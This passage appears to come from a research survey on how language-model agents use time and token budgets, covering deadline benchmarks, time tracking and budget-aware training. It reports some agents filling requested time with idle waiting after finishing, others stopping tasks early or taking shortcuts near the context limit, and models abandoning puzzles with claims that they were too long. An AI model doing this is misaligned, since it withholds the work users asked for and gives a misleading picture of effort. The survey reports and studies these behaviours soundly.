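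Much stronger models still have this problem. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave current models 100 small video games to play through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In one, the player types a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. Each game also has an altered version that doesn't require quick reactions, and the researchers could slow or pause the originals. The table gives the share of games that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved.

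| Condition | Low effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 58% | 75% |
| Altered version without time pressure | 58% | 66% |

At normal speed, the extra reasoning helped the model solve one more game in a hundred and lengthened the average attempt from 4.3 to 7.2 minutes. With the game paused, it helped the model solve 17 more in a hundred. At the highest effort, the model solved 17% of games at a quarter of normal speed and 48% at a sixteenth of normal speed. More reasoning lowered GPT-5's score on Gaia2's time-sensitive tasks. It didn't lower the newer model's score here, but it barely raised it until the game slowed down. The two benchmarks differ too much to show that the newer model handles time better.

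At the highest effort, Astra solved 31% of games when it could write and run programs, up from 9% when it could not. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key on the screen and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. In effect, the model used its slow thinking to build a policy that could react quickly in that game. At low effort, being able to write and run programs raised its score only from 8% to 14%. One of the researchers, playing 20 of the games for the first time, solved nine of them in an average of 2.2 minutes per game.

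### Late decisions and bad decisions

An agent can score low in real time because its decisions come too late or because they are poor. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, separated these two causes for a small network that learned a shooting game by imitating a scripted teacher. They made the teacher wait as long as the network did before each action. Any accuracy the teacher lost was due to the delay, and the remaining gap between the delayed teacher and the network was due to the network's worse decisions.

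On one computer, waiting and worse decisions each lowered shooting accuracy by roughly 6 to 9 percentage points. On another, which almost never skipped a moment of the game, waiting caused no loss, but worse decisions still lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. Faster computation would have helped only on the first computer.

The two parts can also interact. Shin and colleagues simulated a conveyor belt where each decision had to arrive within 400 milliseconds. Once delays exceeded that limit, the teacher's better decisions no longer gave it any advantage.

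Only answers that arrive in time count, and they may be worth more or less than the model's average answer. *Late but Valuable* shows that multiplying the average value of all answers by the fraction that arrive in time can therefore misstate the model's gain. Suppose half of a model's answers arrive in time, and these are worth 0.05 on average while the late ones are worth 0.35. The average over all answers is 0.2, so multiplying gives an expected gain of 0.1, but the model delivers only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.

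In general, if a share t of answers arrives in time, multiplying overstates the delivered gain by

t · (1 − t) · (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers).

Here the error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.075, the difference between 0.1 and 0.025. It is the negative of the covariance between an answer's value and whether it arrives on time, so it is zero if late and on-time answers are equally valuable.

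In the experiment, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had to accept or reject 1,200 simulated laboratory samples, once in a fast mode and once in a thinking mode that let it choose how much to reason. The researchers recorded when each answer arrived and worked out what would have happened under a deadline of 2.1 seconds. A late answer counted as a rejection, so an answer was worth only its expected gain over rejecting the sample, and that gain varied between samples.

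About 45% of the thinking-mode answers arrived in time. They were worth 0.051 on average, while the late ones were worth about five times as much, 0.251. Multiplying the on-time rate by the average value of all the answers predicted a gain of 0.073 per decision, but the actual gain was 0.023. Making the prediction separately within groups of similar decisions lowered it to 0.047, still twice the actual gain. Fast mode gained about 0.048 per decision, so the first prediction wrongly ranked thinking mode above it.

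The main reason is that 96% of the on-time answers in thinking mode contained no thinking. Answers with more than 400 tokens of thinking were worth 0.53 on average, but none of them arrived in time. The model seems to have reasoned mostly where it was useful, then lost the results by missing the deadline. But the researchers couldn't separate the benefit of thinking from differences between the samples, since the samples that got more thinking may also have had more to gain from it.

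The instructions had also allowed 60 seconds, so the model had no reason to hurry. The researchers later told Haiku in thinking mode and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 the real deadline. The delivered gain changed by an estimated 0.02 at most, though the true change could be larger.

In a repeat with 300 new samples, late answers were again worth about three times as much as on-time ones, but fast mode no longer came out ahead. The general warning about multiplying averages is therefore better supported than any claim about which mode is better at 2.1 seconds. The direction of the error from multiplying also depends on what replaces a late answer. When the researchers rescored the answers as if a late answer meant accepting the sample, multiplying understated the advantage of thinking at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds.

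More capable models can lose even more to a deadline. In a separate comparison, Opus 5.5 took a median of 2.8 seconds on easy samples and 7.8 seconds on hard ones. Its answers had an average value of 0.454 when all of them counted, but it had delivered only 0.047 of that by 2.1 seconds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its fast mode had delivered 0.284 by then.

How long an agent takes to think also depends on what else the computer is doing, so the same amount of thinking can meet a deadline on a quiet server and miss it on a busy one. When one graphics chip handled 8 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, 79.2% of answers that used thinking met a 45-second deadline. With 56 requests, only 1.4% did, even though the chip produced three times as many tokens per second in total.

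*Late but Valuable* also tried requesting a fast answer and a thinking answer at the same time, and using the fast one only if the thinking one was late. In a replay of recorded answers over five deadlines, this gained 0.0077 per decision over the better single mode, at 1.78 times the price of thinking alone. A live test with deadlines of 2.1 and 4 seconds was inconclusive. The fast answer serves as a reflex policy, but it can only replace one late decision. In Muppidi's games, the reflex moves also change the position the planner faces next.

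## Whether language-model agents can keep track of time

Pardo's time-aware agents and Manneschi's agent could pace themselves because their inputs included a clock. A language model produces text one token at a time, and nothing in that process measures whether a token took a hundredth of a second or ten seconds. The model has to infer elapsed time from clues in its context, such as timestamps, or call a tool that reads a clock.

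These clues matter a great deal. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long a run they had just finished had taken. With the full record in view, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and other explicit references to time, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, while the error for the newer GPT-6 Astra and for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rose to about 2.6. The stripped records also left out the models' hidden reasoning, so the agents could not see how much they had thought. When the short science questions were excluded from the sample, no agent's typical error exceeded a factor of two, probably because a long list of actions is itself a sign of a long run.

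### Turns, tokens and seconds

A model can count the turns in a conversation exactly, because they are all in its context. Tokens are in the context too, though models estimate their number badly. Seconds depend on things outside the context, such as the speed of the server. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the time an agent takes as

total time = sum over all turns of (generation time + tool time).

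Suppose an agent takes ten turns of 500 tokens each, at 80 tokens per second. If its tools respond instantly, the job takes about 63 seconds, all of it spent generating tokens. If each tool call takes 50 seconds, the job takes more than nine minutes, even though the agent uses the same number of turns and tokens.

The best use of time also depends on how fast the tools are. Quick, shallow turns can work well when tools are fast, but when tools are slow, an agent needs to make good use of each turn. Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on four text adventure games. With instant responses and 50 to 120 seconds to play, an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 32-billion-parameter one on one game because it made more moves. With delays of about 50 seconds per action, the largest model did best on all four games.

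A model also gets no new information about the time while it is reasoning. In one AgentTime run, Fable had 75 seconds (about 6,000 tokens at its usual speed) for a hard chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, which it said it did to pace itself against the requested time. It then took another five minutes to answer. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Fable tends to count the requested time from its first check of the clock, leaving out the thinking it has already done.

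### Negotiating against a clock

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) compared deadlines counted in turns with deadlines counted in seconds. Two copies of a model negotiated a job offer covering salary, bonus, holidays and other terms. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute. Some deals were better for both sides than others, so the agents had a reason to explore different deals, but they had to agree before time ran out.

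GPT-5.1's chat version closed 4% of deals when it was given the time limit only at the start, and 32% when each message also showed the seconds remaining. With a limit of five to nine turns and no clock, it closed 98 to 100%.

The model was therefore able to reach a deal, and it had enough turns to do so. Timed negotiations without a countdown averaged 6.7 messages, while five were enough for 99% of deals under a turn limit. Offers were about equally good with and without the countdown. The main difference was that agents that could see the time left were much more likely to accept an offer.

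The agents without a countdown had no clock, but they knew the speaking rate. At that rate, the average negotiation of 627 words takes about 250 seconds, so an agent that counted words could have estimated most of the elapsed time.

Not knowing the time is only part of the problem, though. In another version, each message told the agent that the deadline was approaching and to act with urgency, but didn't say how much time was left. The agents closed more deals with this reminder than with the exact countdown. This isn't evidence of better timekeeping, since an agent can always hurry without knowing the time, but it suggests that the agents with a countdown often failed to turn "137 seconds left" into a decision to settle.

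In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues also tried telling agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move. The table gives the percentage of deals closed.

| Model | Limit stated once | Told to track the time | Shown the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 chat | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

GPT-5.1 could evidently track time well enough to benefit from it, but didn't until it was told to. Tracking time didn't help GPT-5 mini. In a rerun where speaking took no time, GPT-5 mini closed 21 to 60% of deals while tracking time and at least 95% without tracking it.

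The countdown had a statistically clear benefit in only five of ten model configurations. Several of the others closed almost no deals under any condition, in some cases because long reasoning used up the time after a few messages. The results show that how an agent receives the time can matter as much as whether it receives it. They are evidence about prompting, since nobody trained the models for the task, and the models date from 2025.

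### Working for as long as asked

AgentTime tested newer models on longer jobs, using 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks that ranged from science questions to software engineering and automated research. Each agent did each task three times from scratch. The prompt ended with "Please work on this task for a full" and a time, such as 5 or 20 minutes, that was different for each attempt. The three times for a task usually increased by a factor of four, so the longest was typically 16 times the shortest. Across all tasks, the requested times ran from 75 seconds to 60 hours.

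The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits and ran a timer outside the agent's reach. The requested working time was only an instruction, so nothing forced an agent to continue if it stopped early. Every agent could check a clock.

| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Stopped earlier | Ran longer | Typical factor off | Increase in working time for a 16-fold request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
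| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 12.1-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 5.0-fold |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 1.9-fold |

The last column compares runs of the same task. Longer times were requested for harder tasks, which take longer regardless of the request, so a comparison across tasks would make every agent look more responsive than it was. Within a task, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko modeled working time as proportional to the requested time raised to a power b, where b = 1 means that working time grows in exact proportion to the request. In this fit, when the requested time was 16 times as long, Astra worked 12.1 times as long (b = 0.90) and Fable worked 1.9 times as long (b = 0.24).

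Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed. It ran over time on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. On open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve, b rose to 0.77. On one optimisation problem, when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes. It worked longer when asked for more time, but used less than half the requested time in each case.

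Each agent ran inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and relays messages. Fable ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and the other two in OpenAI's Codex. To check whether the harness caused the difference, the researchers swapped the harnesses on 34 of the tasks. The harness had some effect, but the model mattered far more. Going by the fitted powers, asking for 16 times as much working time would make Fable work 1.2 times as long in Claude Code and 1.9 times as long in Codex. Astra would work 8.7 and 12.8 times as long, respectively.

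Punctuality depended more on the setup. Astra ended 61% of these runs within 5% of the requested time in Codex but only 27% in Claude Code. Part of that drop may come from the outside service used for the swapped runs, because Astra also became less punctual when the researchers changed only the service.

So the difference comes mostly from the models, presumably from their training, but neither company has explained it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that some training environments may emphasise instructions about duration. They also mention that models could learn how long tools take from timestamps in their training data. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

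Fable's result is also weak evidence that it can't tell the time. It could read a clock at any point, and with timestamps in view it could estimate the length of a finished run far more accurately than it matched a requested duration. It may give a requested duration little weight once the task is done, which many users would prefer for a closed-book question.

### Filling the time or using it

An agent that finishes its work early can still end on time by waiting. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 of Astra's on-time runs on tasks that involved more than answering a question. In 11 of them, the agent was still improving the result or running a necessary job in the last fifth of the time. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a command that only waits. Those 14 make up 9% of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify,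 a total that includes runs on questions.

All four of Fable's on-time runs of this kind were still productive near the end, but four runs are too few to compare. Fable also filled time. On one science question, it had its answer about 20 seconds into the requested 75, then kept checking the clock until the time was up.

Rechecking is harder to judge than sleeping because it can catch mistakes, but scores give some idea of how much the extra time helped. Astra worked about 12 times longer at the longest request than at the shortest. For each agent, the score was the same at both on nearly two thirds of tasks, higher at the longest on about a quarter, and lower on the rest. Each agent ran only once per request, and a longer run has no obvious reason to do worse, so if the drops are mostly luck, some of the gains probably are too.

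The technician in the earlier examples would have stopped long before that, unless leftover time was worth nothing. The instruction to work for a full hour makes leftover time worthless, but it doesn't create anything useful to do. On tasks where useful work remained, stopping early lowered the score. Fable scored 36% on one computer-use task when asked to work for 15 minutes, and 100% when asked to work for 60.

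### Predicting how much is still needed

To budget its time, an agent must know how much time is left and predict how long the rest of the job will take. All three AgentTime agents were poor at predicting how long their work would take. Before starting, each gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, while their actual median times without a requested duration were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, even though it could match a requested duration almost exactly. It probably does so by watching the clock, which requires no forecast.

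In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can predict, partway through a task, how much more of a resource it will need. They recorded a model's complete run, then replayed it up to each turn and asked the same model for a prediction. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. The prompt stated how much the model had already used, so the test measured prediction rather than memory. The resource was tokens in three environments: a box-pushing puzzle, web-style search questions and software repair. In the fourth, a simulated warehouse, the resources were money, weeks and storage space.

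In every environment, all five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, underestimated how much they still needed more often than they overestimated it. Even on successful runs, the best model's estimated ranges contained the true figure only about half the time. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at estimating.

The errors on failing runs were the most wasteful. After 60% of the budget was gone, models still rated more than 70% of these runs as feasible, and that share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Lin and colleagues conclude that the warning comes too late to act on, but their next result partly contradicts this. A rule that stopped each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering success rates by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The averages evidently hide many early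 warnings. On the search questions, where runs were very short, the rule saved almost nothing.

Oddly, models underestimated the tokens they would need in BAGEN but overestimated the minutes they would need in AgentTime. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose. Models may overestimate minutes because they learn how long work takes largely from text about people, who are slower. In a preliminary AgentTime study, models gave longer estimates for a skilled human than for themselves, but the difference may have been too small.

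Lin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make these predictions on the box-pushing puzzle. Imitating correct examples raised its accuracy at telling feasible runs from infeasible ones from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting amounts was much harder. After further reinforcement learning, 47% of its predicted ranges contained the true amount, up from 10.5% originally. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed because the model either called everything impossible or gave invalid answers.

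The 90% figure may overstate the model's skill, because small models mostly fail this puzzle, so "impossible" is usually correct. Two other small models trained on the same puzzle reached 73 and 79% accuracy even though none of their ranges contained the true figure. The skill also transferred poorly, as a model trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17 to 36% of its reward.

### Training a model to watch the clock

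BAGEN trained models to predict a budget. Ma and colleagues trained one to keep to it, with limits in seconds. Their model had a tool that reports the elapsed time. It first imitated examples of larger models working within various limits and then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

- 0, if the answer comes after the time limit T
- a small fixed reward, if the answer is on time but wrong
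- the same fixed reward, plus the reward for a correct answer, plus λ · sin((π/2) · t/T), if the answer is correct and takes time t ≤ T.

The last term is the opposite of a length penalty because it gives a correct answer a larger bonus for using more of the available time. The bonus levels off near the limit, with a correct answer getting 71% of it at half the limit and 99% at nine tenths, so an agent with an imprecise sense of time should aim to finish a little early.

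During training, the researchers also multiplied the generation time shown to the model by a factor, to imitate faster and slower computers. If this factor varies, a model can't succeed by learning a fixed number of tokens per second, so it has to check the timer.

They then gave the model three quarters of the time it had taken on each problem without a limit. The table shows the percentage of answers that arrived in time on AIME, on the easier MATH test and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

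| Training | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Imitation | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Ordinary GRPO, no time limit | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Imitation, then timed reinforcement learning | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Timed reinforcement learning added nothing on MATH and about 7 points on AIME, which is two problems out of 30. The third row may be more important, but the paper seems inconsistent about how that model was trained. According to the text, it had also been through the imitation stage, so ordinary training for correct answers would have undone much of its ability to finish on time. The table's caption suggests that it started from the untrained model, in which case ordinary training taught it little about time.

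On AIME, the final model answered seven more problems in time than the original but got only two more right. It also reasoned longer when it had more time, which the untrained Qwen models barely did. This shows that it responded to the limit, but not that the extra reasoning was useful, because training directly rewarded the model for using the extra time.

The largest gains were on machine-learning tasks, such as classifying leaves, where accuracy rose from 32% to 94%. But the imitation stage included many data-science examples, which may explain much of the improvement. Scores on text adventures also rose, from 2.3 to 27.5 on one game. The four games tested were among the 16 used in training, so the higher scores may reflect knowledge of the games more than skill at planning time. Still, *Timely Machine* is the clearest evidence here that training against a clock can change how a language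 model uses its time.

### Stopping early as the context window fills

Long-running agents are also limited by the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near this limit, even if it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety", a name that describes the behaviour and doesn't necessarily imply any feeling.

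Instructions at the start of the prompt didn't stop the behavior, so Cognition repeated them at the end. It also enabled a context window of one million tokens but capped use at 200,000, and the model then behaved normally. The usable space hadn't grown, so the model must have been responding to its estimate of the space it had. Cognition published no figures for this result.

In a rare disclosure about training, Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* says that Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 are told after each tool call how many tokens remain, and that training taught Claude to use this information and persist to the very end of a task. The page compares a model without this information to a contestant in a cooking show without a clock. Yet Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that its wrong estimates were very precise.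 Neither company's account settles whether the countdown wasn't reaching the model in Devin or training to use it had a side effect.

In an engineering post, Anthropic reports the same early wrapping-up in its own long coding sessions. Summarising the earlier conversation to free up space didn't stop it, so the developers periodically started a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. The behaviour was gone in the next model they tried, Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". Anthropic doesn't explain why the behaviour went away. The model's training may have changed, or it may have had no countdown to react to, since the documentation lists the countdown only for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

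*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed. Twelve disks take 4,095 moves. A panel of language models checked each failed attempt for claims that the task was too long to complete. Such claims accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's. The puzzle calls for a single answer rather than an hours-long session, which may be why Sonnet 4.5, the model that prompted the developers' complaints, seldom made such claims here.

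The researchers argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens the solution needs. In attempts with such claims, models overestimated their token use by about 24%, and in the others they underestimated it by 19%. But the models gave these estimates after finishing. A model that gives up early writes less than a full solution, so it will appear to have overestimated if it gives the length of a full solution as its estimate. So the comparison can't show that the overestimate came first.

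Igbinedion and colleagues' training experiment is more convincing. Fine-tuning a model on successful solutions that contained no such claims cut the behaviour by more than half. They take this to mean that giving up is a habit that training can change rather than a limit on the model's ability. The experiment doesn't show how the original models acquired the habit.

With *Task budgets*, Anthropic now offers a token countdown for a whole job as well as for the context window. A developer sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens, and the model receives a count of how many remain as it thinks, calls tools and reads the results. The budget is advisory, but a separate hard limit cuts off any single response that runs too long. The feature works with recent models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but not inside Claude Code, where Fable did poorly at keeping to a requested time. It might not have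 helped there, because it counts tokens rather than time, and a command that runs for an hour and prints one line uses almost none of the budget.

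## Whether a thinking policy learned under one budget works under another

People run most agents under limits that the trainers never tried. Whether an agent's deliberation policy survives the change depends on what kind of change it is:

- The new budget lies within the range used in training, and the agent can see it. The agent only has to match its thinking to a number it has learned to use.
- The new budget is larger than any in training. Researchers call making good use of it extrapolation. The agent has to think for longer than training ever rewarded.
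- The budget changes without notice. The agent will carry on as before unless it can infer the change from its results.

The technician example shows how much a plan learned under one horizon can lose under another. In the queue of hard-to-find faults, with D = 4 and a horizon of 12, the best plan was to spend two ticks diagnosing each of two jobs, each of which then succeeds 75.5% of the time. Suppose the technician keeps using this plan at other horizons.

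| Horizon | Repairs with two ticks per job | Best possible | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.755 | 1.00 | 24.5% |
| 12 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 0% |
| 13 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 8.5% |
| 120 | 15.1 | 15.6 | 3.2% |

The habit does the most harm at a horizon of 8 ticks, where it leaves no time for a second job. It does little harm at 120 ticks, because the extra time goes mostly into more jobs of the same kind. A technician who learned in the 120-tick queue, where one tick per job is best, would lose more by moving to a short queue, completing only 0.65 repairs at a horizon of 8.

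A longer budget matters much more with a single hard problem. The harder job from the comparison of caps and prices succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.85^k after k ticks of diagnosis. A deadline of 8 ticks leaves time for four ticks of diagnosis, which give a 53.0% chance of success. If the deadline moves to 34 ticks and the technician still stops diagnosing after four, the chance stays at 53.0%, although the new deadline leaves time for 30 ticks, which would raise it to 99.3%. Most tests on language models likewise use one problem and a larger allowance of tokens.

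### Budgets within the trained range

In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the gate's input includes the remaining time, and Muppidi and colleagues trained it on games with many different starting clocks. The trained gate heavily favours the shallowest search with 300 ticks, but with 4,100 the same gate spreads its choices much more evenly over the four depths and searches deeply far more often.

In Speed Go, all five test clocks were among the twelve used in training, which ran from 100 to 5,700 ticks, so the result does not test starting budgets the gate had never seen, although the paper presents it as generalisation to different budgets. It does show that one gate can learn several ways of using time and select among them by the clock. The gate would probably also work with a new starting clock within that range, because clocks run down during play and training therefore included most of the values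 in between, though only later in a game.

A language model can receive its budget as part of the question. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems that each ended with an instruction to think for N tokens. N varied at random between 100 and 4,000. A response of L tokens earned

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 · |N − L|,

so missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction lost 0.3. In tests at 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the length. The model ended up about 1% less accurate than one trained with a 4,000-token cap and no instructions about length.

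On average, its maths responses missed the requested length by only 3%, but that average lets responses that are too long cancel out those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this, was 18%. On other kinds of question, the average miss was 20 to 40%. This reward also encourages the model to use its full allowance when a shorter answer would do. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second version that treats N as a maximum. It matched the accuracy of the model without length instructions and sometimes needed half as many tokens as the first version.

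*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu et al., 2025) states the budget in the prompt and inserts a special marker as a reminder each time the model has used another eighth of it. Because the markers stand for fractions, a budget of 10,000 tokens produces the same markers as a budget of 2,000, only further apart. Markers at fixed intervals of 50 or 250 tokens worked less well. With fixed intervals, a long budget also produces markers that a short one never reaches, so the model would need training on each of them.

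*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (Rahman, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents BACR, a method that turns the budget into a vector and adds it to the model's internal state at every layer. Training used budgets from 256 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on the MATH test rose from 52.7% with 512 tokens to 71.8% with 4,096, but these results all come from budgets within the trained range. The paper deserves less weight than the others because its text and results don't always agree. For example, it describes a score of 61.5% as surpassing one of 62.4%.

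*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for longer tasks. In training, an effort setting controlled the token budget and a penalty discouraged length. On a software-engineering test, reinforcement learning widened the range of budgets over which the model's success rate kept rising. The researchers varied the test budget through the same effort setting, so this result, too, is probably evidence about budgets like those used in training.

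### Larger budgets than any in training

Wen and colleagues also tested a budget outside the range they used in training. They ran reinforcement learning with budgets of 6,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens in turn, then with a random mixture of the four. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy in per cent, with the budget not used in training in the last column.

| Model and test | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
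|---|---|---|---|---|
| BudgetThinker, MATH-500 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 87.4 |
| BudgetThinker, AIME 2024 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| Original model, AIME 2024 | 14.8 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 28.9 |

On MATH-500, the trained model solved eight more of the 500 problems when its budget rose from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens, with one attempt at each. It also improved on AIME, but the original model did just as well there at 10,000 tokens. Training evidently preserved the model's ability to use a larger budget but did not improve it. The larger budget was also not entirely new to the model, which had imitated examples of up to about 10,000 tokens before reinforcement learning.

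Training a model with one fixed token cap can make it perform worse than the original model under a larger cap. *Budget Internalization* trained Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of 4,000 tokens. On AIME, the trained model beat the original by 34.8 percentage points when both had 4,000 tokens, but trailed it by 30.2 points when both had 64,000. With the larger cap, the original wrote 27,300 tokens on average and the trained model wrote 5,000. The same reversal appeared in all 18 runs, which covered three small models, each trained with two caps and three random seeds per cap.

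The loss was smaller on tasks where long reasoning had helped less. After training with an 8,000-token cap, the model scored 2.2 points lower than the original on graduate-level science questions and 1.0 point lower on coding problems when both models were allowed 64,000 tokens. Its average coding response shrank from 38,300 tokens to 8,300.

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, give two reasons why ordinary training often fails to extrapolate to budgets longer than the training cap. Training rewards only responses that finish within the cap, so the model learns to finish by then. If the model does continue past the cap, it has to work from texts longer than any it trained on, which tends to produce repetitive, wordy reasoning.

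The variations tried in *Budget Internalization* relate mainly to the first reason. The table shows how many percentage points each trained model scored above or below the original on AIME. The first three were trained by reinforcement learning with an 8,000-token cap, and the last two by imitating the model's own correct answers.

| Training | With 8,000 tokens | With 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
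| Competition problems | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Competition problems, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Grade-school problems | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Imitating answers that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| Imitating answers cut off at 4,000 tokens | +9.3 | −38.4 |

At the start of training, 79% of responses to the competition problems would have exceeded the cap, compared with 24% for the grade-school problems. The model lost more performance at 64,000 tokens when the cap affected more responses.

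Comparing the two imitation runs separates the effect of short reasoning from that of interrupted reasoning. For the interrupted examples, the researchers stopped the reasoning at 4,096 tokens, made the model answer, and kept the response if the answer was right. The longest examples in both sets were about the same length, but only the interrupted ones made the model worse at using a larger budget. A likely reason is that the model can learn to stop either when the work is finished, as in the examples that ended naturally, or at a fixed length regardless of progress, as in the interrupted ones.

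Making the trained model continue didn't restore the lost accuracy. The researchers removed its answer, appended "Wait" and let it go on, up to four times. On AIME this added about 2,600 tokens but didn't improve accuracy. They conclude that training compressed the model's reasoning and didn't just teach it to stop early. The test is rather weak, because even with the extra tokens the model wrote far less than the original model's 27,300 tokens.

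### Checking answers as a use for extra time

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *e3* that a model can extrapolate to more thinking time than it was trained with if it has learned to try, check and try again. Many models are better at recognising a right answer than at finding one. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success and the model checks perfectly, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of finding a right answer (1 − 0.8^10). A model that can't check doesn't benefit from extra attempts in this way, because it doesn't know which answer to give.

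The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and a finished equation is easy to check. After training with caps of 512 to 1,024 tokens, the model kept solving more Countdown problems as its token allowance grew to between 8 and 16 times the cap. In long multiplication, where the model could do little to check its work, 16 times the tokens raised accuracy by at most 2 points.

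The model did extrapolate when it learned to imitate multiplications that included checks before reinforcement learning. The examples came from a stronger model and may have taught more than checking, but this result is still the most direct evidence that extrapolation depends on a particular skill.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen checking by penalizing wrong answers. When the model stops and gives a wrong answer, the update makes each step of that response less likely, including the decision to stop. Some of that probability moves to continuing, for example with another check. When Setlur and colleagues left wrong answers out of the update, the number of attempts per response stopped growing.

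A response that hits the cap also counts as wrong, but it contains no decision to stop, so the update can only discourage the steps that made it long. The same learning rule therefore lengthens thinking under a loose cap and shortens it under a tight one.

Their experiments with different caps fit this. A model trained on easy maths problems with a 4,000-token cap did best when tested with 4,000 tokens, but did not improve when the test budget rose from 8,000 to 32,000. A 16,000-token training cap was too loose, because learning from very long responses is noisy. The model trained with that cap did worse than one trained with an 8,000-token cap, even when tested with 16,000 tokens.

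The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. With a training cap of 8,000 tokens, training only on easy problems gave the best score on the hard AIME 2025 problems when tested at 32,000 tokens. Adding hard problems made responses too short, because most long attempts at them hit the cap.

The full e3 recipe therefore starts with easy problems and a cap of 8,000 tokens, then moves to harder problems and a cap of 16,000. As a rule of thumb, Setlur and colleagues choose the smallest cap at each stage that, if doubled, would improve the current model's score by no more than a fifth.

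A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way kept improving on two maths competitions up to 32,000 tokens, twice its final training cap. It scored 43.8% on AIME 2025, up from 35.5% before. It also made better use of extra tokens without software repeatedly appending "Wait" than with it.

But this may not be full extrapolation. Setlur and colleagues mention that Qwen3's original training already allowed outputs of about 32,000 tokens, so e3 may have preserved and improved an existing ability to reason at that length. This doubt applies less to the Countdown result, because the Llama model wasn't built for long reasoning.

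### Long thinking in short turns

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting each stretch of reasoning to 16,000 tokens. Their model then writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, discards the reasoning, and starts again from the original problem and the summary. Twelve turns allow about 192,000 tokens in total. In training, the model practised continuing from summaries, some of them stored from earlier rounds, and earned reward when a turn ended in a correct answer.

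Accuracy on the November 2025 HMMT maths competition rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with about 512,000. The table shows the effects of the procedure and the training separately. All the models in it are from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 family.

| Model | Uses summaries | Tokens allowed | HMMT accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 16,000 | 39.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 32,000-token cap | no | 32,000 | 48.3 |
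| Specialised reasoning model | no | 81,000 | 62.5 |
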